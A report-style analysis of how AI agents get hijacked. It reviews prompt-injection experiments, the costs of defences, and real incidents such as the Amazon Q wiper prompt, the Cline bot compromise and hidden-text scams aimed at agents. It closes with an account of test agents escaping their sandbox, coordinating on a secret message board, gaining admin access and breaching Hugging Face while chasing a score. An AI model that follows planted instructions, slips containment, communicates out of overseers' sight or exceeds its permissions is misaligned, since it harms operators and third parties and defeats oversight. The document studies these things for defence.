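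The attack was tested mainly on DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, an open model, in a simulated browser where the attacker wanted the agent to take harmful actions on Reddit or on GitLab, a site for sharing code. On the longest tasks, the agent completed the attacker's goal in 67% of the GitLab cases and 78% of the Reddit cases. (The exact percentages imply only 16 of 24 tasks and 14 of 18.) In repeated runs of the long tasks, the agent completed both the attacker's goal and the user's task 48% of the time, so a user who looked only at the result would have had no reason for suspicion in those cases. The rate for the best of six earlier attacks was 17%.

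In a separate test, the attacker wanted the agent to leak private files. The attack succeeded in 25% of the cases on a single run and in 55% when it had three runs, while none of the rival attacks succeeded at all. Chance alone predicts about this much improvement. If each attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

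For p = 0.25 and n = 3, this gives 58%. By the same formula, an attack that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. A 2% success rate may therefore be enough for an attacker who can plant a text where 100 agents will read it.

Longer tasks were easier to hijack, with the success rate rising from 55% on short tasks to 71% on long ones. Liu, Pan and colleagues probed the agent separately and found that the longer it had been navigating, the more likely it was to continue on its current path, whether right or wrong. It also became more likely to judge a correct path to be wrong. This gives the autonomy premise some direct support, since an agent that works for longer without a person's decision is more exposed to attack as well as harder to stop. But the experiment assumes that nobody watches the individual steps, so it doesn't measure how many of these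 hijackings a supervisor would have caught.

Two features of the design raised the rates. The attacker could write on three pages along the route, including the one that agents visited most often. The researchers also simplified the controls for the harmful actions, so that an agent would not seem safe merely because it couldn't use them. Agents running on seven other models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, took at least one step towards the attacker's goal in at least 29% of runs. The commercial models completed the goal less often than the open ones.

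Attackers can also plant images. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. They adjusted an image's pixels until the model tended to respond to a screenshot containing it with a command the attacker had chosen, then placed the image on a web page. They tested five small open models on 120 cases each, 600 in all, combining 15 harmful goals, two web pages and four harmless user tasks.

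They scored each case at three points. The model produced the attacker's command in 507 cases (84.5%), the software around the model recognised it as an action in 282 (47%), and the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted in 122 (20.3%). The successful attacks included copying private keys, changing settings and stopping services. In one, the agent copied a file for the attacker and then went back to installing the program its user had asked for.

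Qwen3.5-4B did what the attacker wanted in 55.8% of its cases. UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced the attacker's command every time but never carried it out, because it clicked in the wrong places or repeated itself. These errors are not a reliable safeguard, since an improved version that clicked accurately could carry out the command.

This attack is much harder to mount than a planted sentence. The attacker has to tune the image on the same model that the victim uses, and the image has to sit in exactly the right place. It produced the command in 11 of 12 trials at its intended position, but failed in all 96 trials at eight other positions nearby. The attack also needed the agent to open a terminal, the window for typing commands, which all four of the harmless tasks already required. A user who has to approve opening a terminal for the real task may therefore not find the request suspicious.

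### From one agent to the whole account

Some demonstrations have no success rate because the researchers wanted to establish what an attacker could gain. *Friendly Fire*, by Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the US research institute AI Now, covers agents that check other people's code for security problems, a use that companies advertise. This job requires an agent to read text from strangers, often with permission to run programs. Milanov and Khlaaf used prompt injection against agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that were examining an untrusted codebase. The agents ran the attacker's commands on the user's own machine despite their built-in safeguards.

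AI Now concludes that agents are unfit for safety-critical and national security work. It argues that human oversight is not enough to change this, because developers in a hurry may trust the agent or tire of its approval prompts. One proof of concept is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. It is easier to accept AI Now's narrower advice that nobody should let an agent read untrusted material while it can run arbitrary code or reach critical systems.

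A flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, shows that the same attack can be more severe when an agent has more autonomy. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that the firm Manifold Security found that any other extension in the browser could trigger the assistant's built-in tasks, including ones that read the user's email, documents and calendar. The assistant did not check whether a click came from a person. Manifold rated the flaw high severity under the default settings and critical for users who had switched on "Act without asking", because the assistant would then read the material silently.

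An attacker may not even need to hijack an existing agent. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's tool for building agents that let an attacker create a new one inside a company after an employee clicked a link. The new agent inherited the employee's access to email, calendar, cloud storage and chat, and could keep working long after the click. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. (Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in such findings.)

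Zenity's research team published its most far-reaching demonstration, AgentCorruption, on 8 October 2026. It targeted AgentCore, Amazon's cloud service for running AI agents. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that anyone who could chat with a single public agent could use one message to obtain the temporary credentials that the agent used within Amazon's cloud. The credentials' default permissions covered every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, so the researchers could download other agents' source code, read private conversations, collect stored keys and call internal agents not meant for public access.

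They could also write to the other agents' long-term memory, where they planted instructions to consult an address the attacker controlled for further instructions before every answer. Stolen credentials of this kind expire within hours, but the planted entries remain, and employees keep talking to what looks like the company's usual assistant.

The other agents in the AgentCorruption demonstration could have had entirely different code and no weakness of their own, since shared permissions were enough to expose them. Failure multiplies differently in Scharre's argument about weapons, where many copies go wrong because they share a flaw.

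Amazon disputes that this was a vulnerability and calls the behaviour expected and documented. Zenity says it reported the route to the credentials in December 2025 and the broad permissions in January 2026. Amazon made the initial step harder in February. The permissions were still unchanged on 22 June, and Zenity found them much narrower on 29 September. Customers who kept the default settings were therefore exposed for at least five months after Zenity reported the permissions.

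Other researchers have independently found similar weaknesses. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a starter toolkit for AgentCore created permissions so broad that one agent could compromise every other AgentCore agent in the account. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* that one compromised agent on Google's AI platform could take over all the others in the same project. An attacker needed only one edit permission.

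### What the defences achieve and what they cost

The cheapest defence is to remind the agent, in its standing instructions or in every message, not to follow instructions from outside. Another is to filter what the agent reads, with a separate model that removes suspicious passages. Liu, Pan and colleagues tried both against their own attack, on the long GitLab tasks:

| Defence | Attacker's goal completed | User's task completed under attack |
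|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 75% |
| Reminder in the standing instructions | 29% | 58% |
| Reminder in every message | 13% | 58% |
| Restating the user's task after everything the agent reads | 13% | 50% |
| Filtering pages that fail a first check | 4% | 50% |
| Filtering every page | 4% | 58% |

Every defence helped, but each also reduced the number of user tasks the agent finished. With about 24 tasks, the fall from 75% to 58% is a difference of four tasks, which is too small to rank the defences reliably by how much they reduced task completion. The reminders also worked less well than they appear to from the left-hand figures. The agent still took at least one step towards the attacker's goal in more than 90% of runs, although it completed the goal in far fewer.

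The filters did far more damage when the agent was working through folders of files. They stopped the attack completely, but they also removed the listings the agent needed to navigate, so it finished none of its user's tasks.

Developers can instead train the model to resist injections. They run an automated attack tool against it, keep each injection that works, and reward the model for completing the user's task despite the injection. This training usually also makes the model worse at ordinary tasks. He et al. tried several versions of it on two small models and measured how many of AgentDojo's 97 tasks each model could finish when not under attack. Qwen3-4B fell from 62% before training to between 49% and 61% afterwards, and Llama-3.1-8B fell from 40% to between 15% and 30%.

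The likely reason is that the model learns to stop whenever something looks suspicious. In the usual form of this training, a run scores 1 if the agent completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and 0 otherwise. An agent that ignores the attack but stops halfway gets the same 0 as one that sends the attacker the files, so the score doesn't distinguish between the two failures.

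In November 2026, He and colleagues reported that training a model on more attacks can leave it with a weaker defence. They compared two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had seen. The most successful kind hijacked the PISmith copy in 47.5% of the test tasks and the RL-Hammer copy in 27.5%.

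They attribute this to the larger collection's lack of variety. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it earns the most reward by repeating it in new words. Both tools had checks to encourage variety, but the checks measured wording, and RL-Hammer's developers found that their tool could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes another attack tool, likewise notes that most earlier tools aim for success and do not directly aim for variety.

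The result is easy to overstate. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the test had only 40 tasks, so the gap is 19 hijackings against 11. Zorz and colleagues ran the comparison in four set-ups, and the larger collection did worse in three of them, but the differences were only one or two tasks in every set-up except the one just described. The collections also differed in the tools that produced them, not just in size. Training did not make the agents easier to hijack than they were before. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken all of them on the untrained Qwen3-4B, and even the weaker of the two trained copies resisted in more than half.

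Their remedy, PIPETTE, is a better test of the explanation. It uses a language model to describe how each successful attack works, and then reduces these descriptions to a list of recurring techniques. The attack tool earns an extra reward for novelty:

extra reward = (1 if the attack works, otherwise 0) × (1 − share of the attack that known techniques explain)

Reworded old tricks and new tricks that fail therefore earn almost nothing extra. PIPETTE also gives the model more detailed feedback in training, so it can learn to ignore an injection and still finish the job. After training, static attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against both small models. Attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times broke up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The trained Qwen3-4B finished 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% for the original.

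This is encouraging, and it suggests that Ye and colleagues are somewhat too gloomy in seeing training as an endless chase after new tricks. A model that has seen many techniques may cope reasonably well with unfamiliar ones. But a success rate of up to 10% for a persistent attacker is still high when the agent has access to a bank account.

Other defences don't depend on the model's judgement. One approach uses the surrounding software to separate trusted commands from untrusted data, either by restricting the steps an agent can take or by checking each action against the user's request. Liu, Pan and colleagues mention two such designs, CaMeL and Task Shield, but tested only reminders and filters, so they did not measure how well separation would hold up against WebTrap. Separation should mainly hinder tasks in which the agent has to learn what to do next from what it reads. For example,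 if a user asks the agent to deal with whatever a colleague's email requests, strict separation would block legitimate requests as well as attacks.

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces what an attacker gains by hijacking it, though hijacking remains possible. In AgentCorruption, an agent with its own narrow set of permissions would have exposed only itself, however easily an attacker obtained its credentials. Amazon's later changes had a similar effect, since the default permissions no longer let one agent call the others, read private conversations or fetch stored secrets. Unit 42 observes that the toolkit's broad defaults made it quick to get started. The main drawback of narrower permissions is the effort of determining what each agent needs, but this seems a smaller drawback than a filter that stops an agent from doing its job.

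### From a success rate to a risk

These experiments establish the possibility half of the hijacking premise about as firmly as anyone could ask. They don't show how often hijackings happen, because in a test every run contains an attack. For an operator, the expected number is roughly

hijackings = tasks × share of tasks that meet an attack × success rate

Laboratory tests can measure how often attacks on AI agents succeed, but not how often agents face attacks in actual use. The number of hijackings depends on both. Suppose a company's agents carry out 10,000 tasks a week and 20% of attacks succeed. The company can expect two hijackings a week if one task in 1,000 is attacked, and 200 if one in ten is.

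Attack success rates in these tests may also differ from those in ordinary use. He and colleagues chose tasks they knew were weak spots, and the WebTrap attackers could write on the pages that agents visited most, so their success rates are probably higher than an average user would face. Benchmarks made up of well-known attacks give rates that are too low, because developers have trained their models on similar attacks.

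Most of the models attacked in the experiments above are small, cheap or at least a generation old, so an operator using a leading model of late 2026 can't assume the same success rates apply. Stronger models may resist attacks better, as the commercial ones did against WebTrap, but they are also less likely to fail at the attacker's task once they have accepted it. Attack tools are improving too. *AutoPI* mentions one that practises on progressively tougher models so that it can attack the leading ones.

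## Real attacks in which outsiders took over AI systems

As of late 2026, many people attack AI systems outside the laboratory, but it is much harder to find out how often they succeed. An outsider can plant an instruction that no agent reads, that an agent reads but ignores, or that an agent follows without harming anyone. Press reports tend to call all of these hacks, so it helps to check how far the attacker got in each case.

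### A wipe command in an official Amazon release

In July 2025, a hacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that runs as an extension in the code editor Visual Studio Code. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025).

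Amazon develops the extension publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and strangers can propose changes. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, traces the break-in to an access token, which works like a password for software. The token was stored in the settings of the system that builds the extension, and it had more permissions than it should have. The hacker could use it to write directly into the extension's code without deceiving the model or any user, and the release process automatically included the addition in version 1.84.0.

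The hacker says they proposed a change and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". SC Media dates that proposal to 13 July, while HackMag's *Hacker Injected Data Destruction Commands into Amazon’s AI Assistant* puts it in late June. Both date the release to 17 July.

The addition contained a prompt that gave an AI agent the goal "to clean a system to a near-factory state", according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. TechRadar's *Hacker adds potentially catastrophic prompt to Amazon's AI coding service* reports that the targets included cloud resources as well as the user's own files. Programmers often give a coding assistant access to both, so a working version could have destroyed a great deal.

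The code destroyed nothing because, AWS found, a syntax error had kept it from running. The hacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's AI "security theater", so the error may have been deliberate. Either way, the error protected users, rather than any check by Amazon.

Outside security researchers reported the change. In its first bulletin, on 23 July, AWS described an "attempted" modification and said no end users were affected. By 25 July it had revised the bulletin to acknowledge that the malicious code had been released with the extension. AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew version 1.84.0 and told users to move to 1.85.0. The hacker had reportedly wanted to see whether Amazon would admit what had happened, and McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, wrote that, if so, AWS had failed the test.

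The incident did not show whether the model would have obeyed, so it is weak evidence about models but good evidence about the software around them. It also suggests that a human check would do the most good before release. An Amazon reviewer who read the change would have had an easy decision, because it contained a plain-English instruction to wipe a computer, and rejecting it would have protected every user. Approval prompts on users' own machines would have depended on each user's attention.

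Those prompts had gaps in any case. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a bulletin from that October, describes malicious files that could lead the assistant to run certain commands without human confirmation. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious project run commands automatically when a user opened it. The user first had to answer a prompt about whether to trust the project, but that is a much vaguer question than whether to run a particular command.

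### The stolen release of Cline

The attack on Cline, an open-source coding assistant, began with a separate AI bot that its maintainers set up on 21 December 2025. The bot ran on Anthropic's Claude and sorted the problem reports that users file on GitHub. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) acknowledges that anyone with a GitHub account could file a report and that the bot could run commands while analysing it. A stranger could therefore put an instruction in the title of a report and have the bot carry it out.

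The bot had few permissions. It could read the code and write in the reports, but not change the code. However, it shared a cache with the job that built Cline's nightly releases. A cache is a store of files that automated jobs keep so that they don't have to fetch everything again. An attacker who controlled the bot could fill the cache past GitHub's limit of 10 gigabytes, which makes GitHub delete existing entries, and then store doctored files under the names that the nightly job expected. When the nightly job next ran, it would load those files and run the attacker's code with access to the tokens for publishing Cline.

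Any attacker with a GitHub account could exploit the flaw, as security researcher Adnan Khan explained in *Clinejection* (2026). He had reported it privately on 1 January, but Cline did not act until he made it public 39 days later, on 9 February. Cline then removed the bot within half an hour and started replacing its tokens. One was for npm, the registry from which people install Cline's command-line version, and there somebody deleted the wrong token. They checked afterwards, but the management page did not show the exposed token and so listed no active ones.

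At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline. The program itself was identical to the previous version, but the intruder had added one line to the release that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users had not asked for. The firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, and Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. After eight hours, Cline published a clean version and revoked the token. Cline doesn't say who spotted the rogue release. Its audit found no stolen user data and no other unauthorised release.

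The harm was slight because the intruder chose a harmless payload. The same line could have installed a program that stole passwords.

Nobody disputes that the publishing token was compromised. The thief most likely got it by hijacking the bot, but this is not completely certain. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that an unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had published. Cline only describes what an attacker could have done, though it credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in its nightly jobs. Khan, quoted in the AI Incident Database, says he ran his test only on a copy of Cline's repository.

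The case weakens the argument for relying on human oversight alone. People left a precise warning unanswered for more than five weeks, then made an error under pressure, then trusted a page that misled them. Requiring a maintainer to approve each command the bot ran for a stranger would probably have blocked the attack, but it would also have removed most of the reason for having a bot. Most of Cline's remedies work without anyone watching. Jobs that handle publishing credentials no longer use the cache, and each release now needs cryptographic proof of which code it came from, so there is no permanent npm token to steal. One remedy does rely on people, who must now test that the old credential has stopped working whenever they replace one.

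### Text left for passing agents

The attackers in those two cases targeted the makers of one product. Others leave instructions on web pages for AI agents that visit. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described two such campaigns in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

One site posed as documentation for a piece of Python software. Its makers filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for help with a programming error would find it near the top of the results. They placed some of the text far off the left edge of the screen, where people would not see it but an agent reading the page's code would. This hidden text presented a $3 developer licence as the way to fix the error. The site took payment by card or in cryptocurrency (about 0.0012 ether), then generated a fake key. Human visitors could also see the payment options, so the scam targeted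 both people and agents. Zscaler traced ten GitHub repositories that led to similar sites.

Amit Banker, a director at Zscaler, told SC Media he suspects that the attackers kept the sums low on purpose, to avoid fraud alerts and stay within the spending limits that operators set for agents. If he is right, the attackers adapted to fixed limits. The limits still do some good, because an attacker who can take only $3 at a time has to deceive many agents to steal a large sum.

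There is no proof that the attackers deceived any AI agents. Their wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts than the site asked for, and Zscaler thinks these may have come from earlier scams. Zscaler then built its own agent, gave it a payment tool with no spending limit, and sent it to the site in a closed test with no real money. It ran the test with 26 models, and four made the payment: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", which overstates the result of a laboratory test.

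The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to instruct models to rank the fake site as the official one. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when Zscaler also gave them the real site. When the real site was missing, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake among other search results, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when shown only the fake page. An operator can easily apply this finding by giving an agent the real addresses of the services it uses.

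Companies, as well as criminals, have sent instructions to other people's agents. Around 1 December 2026, a developer's agent had been querying Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese cloud provider, through the company's official command-line tool for about an hour when it stopped getting normal answers. Some replies were instead 7,153 bytes of English addressed to the agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) lists the information requested, including the computer's login name and public internet address and the agent's model, current task and instructions. Cornelißen's *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how the text pressed the agent to comply, with a threat to reject its requests and a promise that a special code would unlock further ones.

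The developer sent nothing back. He repeated the request from a separate program and confirmed that the reply came over a connection with Alibaba's own valid certificate, which suggested that the prompt came from the service itself and not from a tampered copy of the tool. The company then confirmed this, saying that a high rate of calls had triggered a measure against automated abuse, that it wanted the details only for security purposes, and that it would no longer send such measures as prompts. The Hacker News notes that this does not fully explain the prompt, since a single request carrying the tool's identifier brought it back. Another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. Nothing published so far shows that any agent handed over data.

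An agent that complied would have served an outsider by giving away its operator's private information. This was therefore an attempted hijacking, whatever Alibaba's motive and even though the company is large.

### An attack agent running on other people's models

In October 2026, the security firm Symantec described an attack closer to the worst combination, a hijacked AI system that works with nobody directing it. Symantec had put a decoy on the internet that looked like an unprotected AI model. That summer, someone's attack tool found the decoy and sent it a full set of working instructions, as if it were a real model.

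The tool was searching for a model to do its planning. Once connected, the model was to scan the internet for targets, break into common types of web software, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. A setting that the attackers called "Skynet" mode would let it continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval, which would take more than eleven days at ten seconds a step. According to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026), the request came with about 74 tools and text meant to overcome the model's training to refuse. Part of that text described collecting secret keys as ordinary development work, and another part cast the model as a devoted companion for whom any refusal would be a betrayal.

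The owner of a hijacked model pays for the computing and may look like the source of the attacks, while the attackers stay anonymous and avoid account bans. Symantec's researchers say none of the individual techniques is new, but they think the combination matters because it lowers the skill an attacker needs (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*).

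This only partly fits the fear of a hacked AI that acts on its own. An outsider uses somebody else's model against the owner's wishes, and the model chooses the steps, but people set the goal. The attackers took an unguarded model that had no task or tools of its own and connected it to their own harness, rather than turning a working agent against its operator. Only the model was stolen. Symantec also captured only the plan for an attack, because the decoy ran none of the instructions. The figure of 100,000 is therefore a limit written into a prompt, and nobody has shown how many steps the tool completed against a real victim.

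There have been other, similar attempts. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* reports that in March 2026 someone sent a kit of 150 hacking tools to an exposed model server. Sysdig (2026) saw an attacker use exposed models to control an automated hacking tool on 12 June. It also cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a program for running AI models on one's own machines. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a campaign that resold access to other people's models. The firm Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions from that campaign on its decoys between December 2025 and January 2026.

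Human approval of each step offers no more protection here than against a deliberately built rogue AI, because the attackers would do the approving. A password and a usage cap would protect the model's owner better, and someone might eventually notice the bill.

### When the brake is part of the hacked machine

Attacks on vehicles and robots can cause physical harm. In 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee while Andy Greenberg, a journalist who had agreed to the experiment, was driving it on a highway near St. Louis. They got in through the car's internet-connected entertainment system and cut the transmission. Greenberg wrote in Wired that pressing the accelerator no longer moved the car. In a car park, they also disabled the brakes. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

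The Jeep hack is the clearest historical case of a supervisor losing control of a machine, although it was a demonstration rather than a crime and the Jeep contained essentially no AI. Drivers watch a machine more closely than almost anyone watches a software agent, and Greenberg knew that an attack was coming. His attention didn't help because his commands had to pass through electronics that the attackers already controlled.

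In May 2024, hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in several American cities, Australia's ABC News reported. Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, saw in the app that a stranger was using his robot's camera and remote control. He changed the password and restarted the robot, but racist abuse soon began blaring from its speaker in front of his family. He finally stopped it by switching the robot off. Ecovacs blamed passwords that the owners had used on other sites. Researchers had already pointed out another weakness. Only the official phone app checked the PIN protecting the camera, so an intruder who didn't use the app could skip the check.

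In September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of several Unitree robots, including humanoids and four-legged models. The flaw let a nearby attacker take full control of a robot's computer, and a compromised robot could infect others within range. Unitree replied that it had finished most of the fixes. The disclosure came from research, not from an attack in the wild. In Darknavy's demonstration with a Unitree humanoid, the owner's controller stopped working before the robot lunged at a reporter, which illustrates how full control could endanger people nearby.

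These cases bear out Scharre's warning that one hack can both misdirect a remotely supervised weapon and block the command to stop it. A power switch works because it bypasses the hacked software, but somebody has to be close enough to reach it. A software agent needs an equivalent control held elsewhere, such as a server that can cancel the agent's keys. Cline stopped its intruder this way by revoking the token, after wrongly believing for a week that it had already revoked it.

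### Longer attacks, mostly by researchers

The best source for a trend across individual cases is the catalogue in *The Promptware Kill Chain* by Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026). They argue that prompt injection has grown into a kind of malicious software, which they call promptware, and they divide an attack into seven stages, though an attacker can skip some. The attacker gets an instruction into the system, overcomes the model's refusals, has the model find out what it can reach, makes the instruction persist between sessions, sets up a channel for sending new orders, spreads the attack to other systems or users, and finally does the damage.

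The paper catalogues 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Its table lists 22 that went through at least four stages, although the abstract gives the figure as "at least twenty-one".

| Period | Entries | Four or more stages | Persisted between sessions | Spread further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 | 12 | 8 |

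The early attacks ended once a chatbot had leaked data or given a manipulated answer. In March 2024, researchers built a worm, Morris II, that made email assistants copy it into their outgoing messages. That October, another demonstration planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made the chatbot repeatedly fetch new instructions from a web page. In 2025, a calendar invitation made Google's assistant operate home devices and start covert surveillance through Zoom. Seven of the 21 most recent entries concern coding assistants, which can run commands and often hold passwords.

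These were demonstrations, and so were most of the other entries. The clear exception is Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet. In November 2024, somebody talked it into paying out $47,000, which Brodt and colleagues count as the first real financial loss caused by promptware. But Freysa was a public game whose makers invited people to try this, and the money was the prize.

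The table records what skilled researchers could do to real products. It is good evidence that attacks on them can now go further, but poor evidence of how often criminals carry out such attacks. Three entries are very few to represent 2023. Researchers also get more attention for longer, more alarming attack chains, which would raise the numbers even if criminals had changed nothing. Part of the trend probably comes from the products, since an assistant with no memory and no tools gives an attacker no way to extend the attack.

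Two of the demonstrations involved human oversight. In one, an attack delivered through a message got around the approval step in the coding assistant Cursor and made it run the attacker's commands. In the other, the security firm Trail of Bits used a planted problem report to make GitHub Copilot add a backdoor to a software project in a form that could pass human code review. Brodt and colleagues still recommend asking users to confirm important actions, but they say this reduces the risk without preventing exploitation, because people make mistakes.

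### Many attempts, few proven losses

Attackers clearly try to take over AI systems. Symantec's decoy logged more than 127,000 outside requests, though Markovic makes clear that most were probes and attempts with stolen keys, which fall far short of a takeover. Proven losses are much rarer. The fake Postmark package did copy its users' emails to a stranger, and hackers did gain access to Ecovacs devices in people's homes. But the Amazon prompt never ran, Cline's intruder did almost nothing with a very valuable token, and nobody has identified a victim of the $3 licence.

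Some of this gap may come from weak reporting. A company that finds a hijacking has reasons to play it down, and AWS initially described an attack as an attempt although it had reached customers. Security firms sell protection, so they have an incentive to play attacks up. Neutral summaries can also mislead. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents with short descriptions written by AI. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) attributes financial losses to the campaigns that Zscaler documented, although Zscaler did not establish any losses. OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025) says "safeguards" prevented damage, but AWS says a syntax error did.

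These cases show that outsiders do gain control of AI products in ordinary use, and of the systems that build and publish them, which supports the hijacking premise. They do not provide a rate that an operator could use to calculate risk. They support the autonomy premise less than one might expect, because the longest delay in any of them, the 39 days that Khan's warning went unanswered, was unrelated to the agent's speed.

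The known cases are also a biased sample because they include only attacks that people noticed. The Alibaba text interrupted the developer's work, and the vacuum cleaners shouted. An attack like WebTrap, which lets the agent finish its user's task, might never appear in any records.

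## Incidents in which AI systems exceeded their instructions without being hacked

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were pursuing a high score on a test by means that nobody had authorised, and no outsider had hijacked them. Both companies and two research groups have published accounts of the incident, so readers can check what the people in charge knew at each point and what they did about it.

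### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in an isolated environment with no internet access, but the agents got out and reached other companies' systems.

According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, on 26 May, well before the break-in, agents in training runs obtained internet access they should not have had. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent do this and use a message board that agents had improvised on a shared internal service.

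On 27 June, a security tool alerted staff to unusual activity on the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

Nearly everything needed for human-on-the-loop oversight was in place. The alert arrived, people identified its source correctly, and they could have ended the run. OpenAI gives no reason for their advice, but a likely one is that a hacking test sets off hacking alerts even when it is going to plan, so the person on call learns little from another alert.

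Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic knocked the service offline. Staff opened a security incident the next day and found that an intruder had administrator control of the service. The intruder was the agents, which had held that control since 26 June. Staff shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 6 July. Testing resumed on 7 July with the same models and the same tasks. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the incident did not realise that the message board existed or what it implied, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call staff had seen it in June.

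The agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. They first extracted data from Hugging Face's systems on 11 July and continued until Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached its data.

OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets from OpenAI's cloud and created a new administrator account for themselves. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted Hugging Face and learned that both companies had probably been investigating the same intruder. That day, the responders also blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the test environments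 off from outside networks. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved, an unreleased research prototype. Four days later, staff found another version from the same family still running and shut it down too.

Containment came 12 days after the agents got onto the internet on 8 July, but that was only their first access after the rebuild. The delay was 55 days counted from 26 May, and 23 days counted from the alert of 27 June. In the harm formula, this delay is the time until somebody stops the system. People spent very little of it trying to stop anything, and OpenAI's staff needed about a day once they decided to act.

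### What the agents reached

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, databases and internal messaging. They copied some private data and placed parts of it in public repositories. They went from their first command on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

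The agents also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but nobody merged it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that there was no sign of tampering with public models or datasets and that the company's published software was clean. OpenAI found no effect on its customers. Earlier in the incident, the agents had used a customer's account at an unnamed company and broken into software that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud provider.

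Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed. The high failure rate isn't very reassuring, because an attacker who can easily make thousands of attempts needs only a few to work.

Hugging Face detected the attack with a system in which a language model sorts security signals from everyday noise. Its staff then tried to analyse the attackers' log with commercial AI models, but these refused because a log full of attack commands looks like a request for help with an attack. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines and finished in hours a job that they say would usually take days. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. The intrusion ran over a weekend, so this change suggests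 that some of the delay came from alerts not reaching staff quickly enough.

### Why the agents went so far

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns behind the behaviour: the agents tried to cheat, kept going on tasks that looked impossible, communicated without permission, and took on goals from one another.

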